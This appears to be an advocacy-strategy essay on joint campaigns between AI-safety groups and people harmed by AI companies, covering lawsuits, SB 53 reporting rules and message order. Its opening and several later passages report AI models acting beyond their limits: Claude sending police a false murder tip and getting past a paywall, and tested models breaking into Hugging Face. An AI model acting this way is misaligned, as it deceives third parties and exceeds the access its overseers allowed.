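In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked it as spam, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In another case, Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

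The people harmed by flagged users have suffered far more. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in British Columbia. The law firm Edelson (2026) filed seven suits against OpenAI for clients there. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence eight months before the attack, and that a safety team found the threat credible and urged the company to tell the police. They also allege that managers overruled the team and closed the account, and that the shooter then opened another. OpenAI admits that it did not alert the police, and Sam Altman has apologised. The woman in the stalking case alleges something similar about an account that a reviewer restored.

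The table applies the seven tests, taking the claimants' allegations as true.

| Test | Hugging Face | Owners of websites that Anthropic's models affected | People harmed by flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifiable people already harmed | A known firm, but few people felt the harm | Known public bodies, with little damage | Yes: people killed, injured or stalked |
| 2. An AI company's decision to blame | Yes: OpenAI ran the test and failed to contain it | Yes: Anthropic let models under test use the live internet | Yes, though the attacker shares the blame |
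| 3. Organised and willing to speak | Published its findings but did not join the nonprofits' suit | Can complain, but unlikely to campaign | Suing, mostly through one law firm |
| 4. Public sympathy | Little for the firm, much alarm at the event | Little | Very strong |
| 5. Shared cause | Yes, for loss of control | Yes, in a mild form | Yes, for deliberate attacks |
| 6. Remedy overlap | High if it asks for secure testing and prompt reports | The same | Moderate, if companies must report dangerous users |
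| 7. Outlasts a settlement or narrow law | Only if break-ins continue | Only if incidents continue | Probably, until a law requires reports |

The owners of hacked systems share a cause and a possible remedy with people who fear loss of control, but they make poor spokespeople for a campaign. Hugging Face is a technology company whose business depends on other people's models, so a halt to new ones could hurt it. Google, which the nonprofits are suing, has also invested in Hugging Face. Public bodies will seldom lead a campaign against a company whose software they may want to buy. An advocate could use these incidents as evidence without asking their victims to speak.

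People may also stop finding such incidents alarming. The nonprofits list the bypassed paywall in the same sentence as the Australian health database, and their opponents will focus on the paywall. A campaign should cite two or three serious incidents and say how much damage each one did.

The people harmed by flagged users are much better placed to lead a campaign. Most people will blame the Tumbler Ridge killer first, but if the lawsuits are right, OpenAI staff recommended a call to the police that might have saved lives. A company would detect someone planning a biological attack in a similar way, through an automatic flag, a reviewer's judgment and a manager's decision. The connection with loss of control is weaker, because a system acting on its own has no dangerous user for the company to report.

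California law already imposes something like the duty these claimants want. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who learns that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The claimants would need judges or legislators to extend that duty to chatbot companies, whose staff see far more people and know each of them less well. If reviewers judged one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users dangerous enough to report, the police would get 800 reports a week. Many would be mistaken, and some users in distress might stop asking for help. The duty would also not cover anyone who ran a downloaded model on their own computer.

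In another Edelson case, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, 36, alleges that Google's Gemini drew his son into delusions that led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport before he killed himself. If a court agrees, the failed attack could count as the kind of near miss for which some lawyers want punitive damages.

### How to run a joint campaign

If a safety group wants to campaign with families whose relatives were killed by a flagged user, the group and the families would need to agree on the cause, the demand, how to use the families' stories, the order of points in the message and what to do if someone offers a deal.

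The families and the safety group should start by writing one sentence about the cause that both would sign and that evidence could disprove, such as "managers ignored their own safety staff". "Greed" would be easier to agree on but wouldn't help anyone decide what to demand. But a precise claim can fail in court. If internal emails show that the reviewers were themselves unsure, both the families' case and the warning about catastrophe get weaker. The safety group should therefore look for the same failure in other cases before it relies on this one.

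The partners would also need to word their demand carefully. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some safety incidents, but a flagged user who is still planning an attack would probably not count. The partners could ask the state to extend the law to credible plans to kill people that a developer's own reviewers have identified. They would then have to agree on how many deaths a plan must threaten. If they kept SB 53's threshold of more than 50 victims, the law might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge case. Without a minimum, officials could receive so many reports that they miss a plot to make a pathogen. One solution is to have developers report every credible threat to the police and only threats of mass death to the state's safety office.

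A campaign with hacked firms could instead ask California to drop SB 53's injury requirement for loss of control and to make developers notify the owner within three days when their models enter a system. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably qualify as an incident under the current law only if the models had deceived OpenAI. These changes would help the next victim and give the state an early warning, and Hugging Face could support them without supporting a halt.

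Partners often fail to agree on a demand because each keeps adding items. Starting with a small demand can build trust. The Alliance for Secure AI had already signed the brief that LASST organised in defence of California's training-data law, and a LASST lawyer now represents the Alliance and the other nonprofits in the November suit. Defending one disclosure law together doesn't prove that the partners would stay united in seeking a halt, but they had at least worked together before they asked for one.

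Before using anyone's story, the campaign needs the person's informed consent to the whole message, including the part about catastrophe. Someone may agree to help with "AI safety" and then find a photograph of their dead child beside a claim that AI could kill everyone. The campaign should show each claimant the finished advertisement, say who is paying for it and explain that copies may stay online even if the claimant later withdraws. It should ask for consent again before each new use. The claimant's lawyer should see the advertisement before it runs, because the company's lawyers will read it and can question the claimant about it under oath.

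Even when a claimant consents, other relatives may object. In the Connecticut murder-suicide, the mother's estate and her son's estate are suing OpenAI separately, and an advertisement that one side approves could portray the other side's relative as a monster. A campaign should look for relatives who might object, not just consult whoever signed the complaint. It should also tell claimants that talk of extinction may lose them some supporters, since people who want stricter reporting may not believe that AI could end the world.

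The message should begin with the present harm, move to a recent incident and end with the future risk. An advertisement might begin with the allegation that managers overruled staff who wanted to call the police about a dangerous user. It could then describe the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's alleged delay in noticing it, and end with the companies' own warnings about stronger models and the one measure the partners want. Conservatives in Engagious's focus groups took the danger seriously only after hearing about the break-in, which offers some support for this order.

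This order can fail at each step. Viewers may remember only the killing and ask for a gun law. The break-in may seem like a change of subject unless the advertisement makes clear that both stories concern warnings a company missed or ignored. Jumping to human extinction at the end may lose people who would have accepted a warning about weapons, which did better in the American message test. The nonprofits seem to have seen this problem. They tell the court that AI could kill everyone, but Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) has "bioweapons and cyberattacks" in its title.

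The partners should also agree in writing, in advance, on what happens if a company or a legislator offers one of them a deal. The families must remain free to settle, but the partners can promise to warn each other of offers when the law allows, and never to endorse a deal that would cancel the other's protection. A family can also ask its lawyer to negotiate for the right to keep speaking and to publish documents.

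Such an agreement does not help if a confidentiality clause stops a family from mentioning the offer. The partners could agree that if a family stops answering messages, the campaign will stop using its story. The safety group might also leave, for instance if legislators offered it a deal that required strong audits of advanced models but overrode state chatbot laws. The families should know in advance whether the group would accept.

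The November plaintiffs could face the same problem. A company could offer the Heat Initiative better protection for children and offer the Alliance for Secure AI outside audits of its models. Each would get something it wants, and the company could go on training more capable systems.
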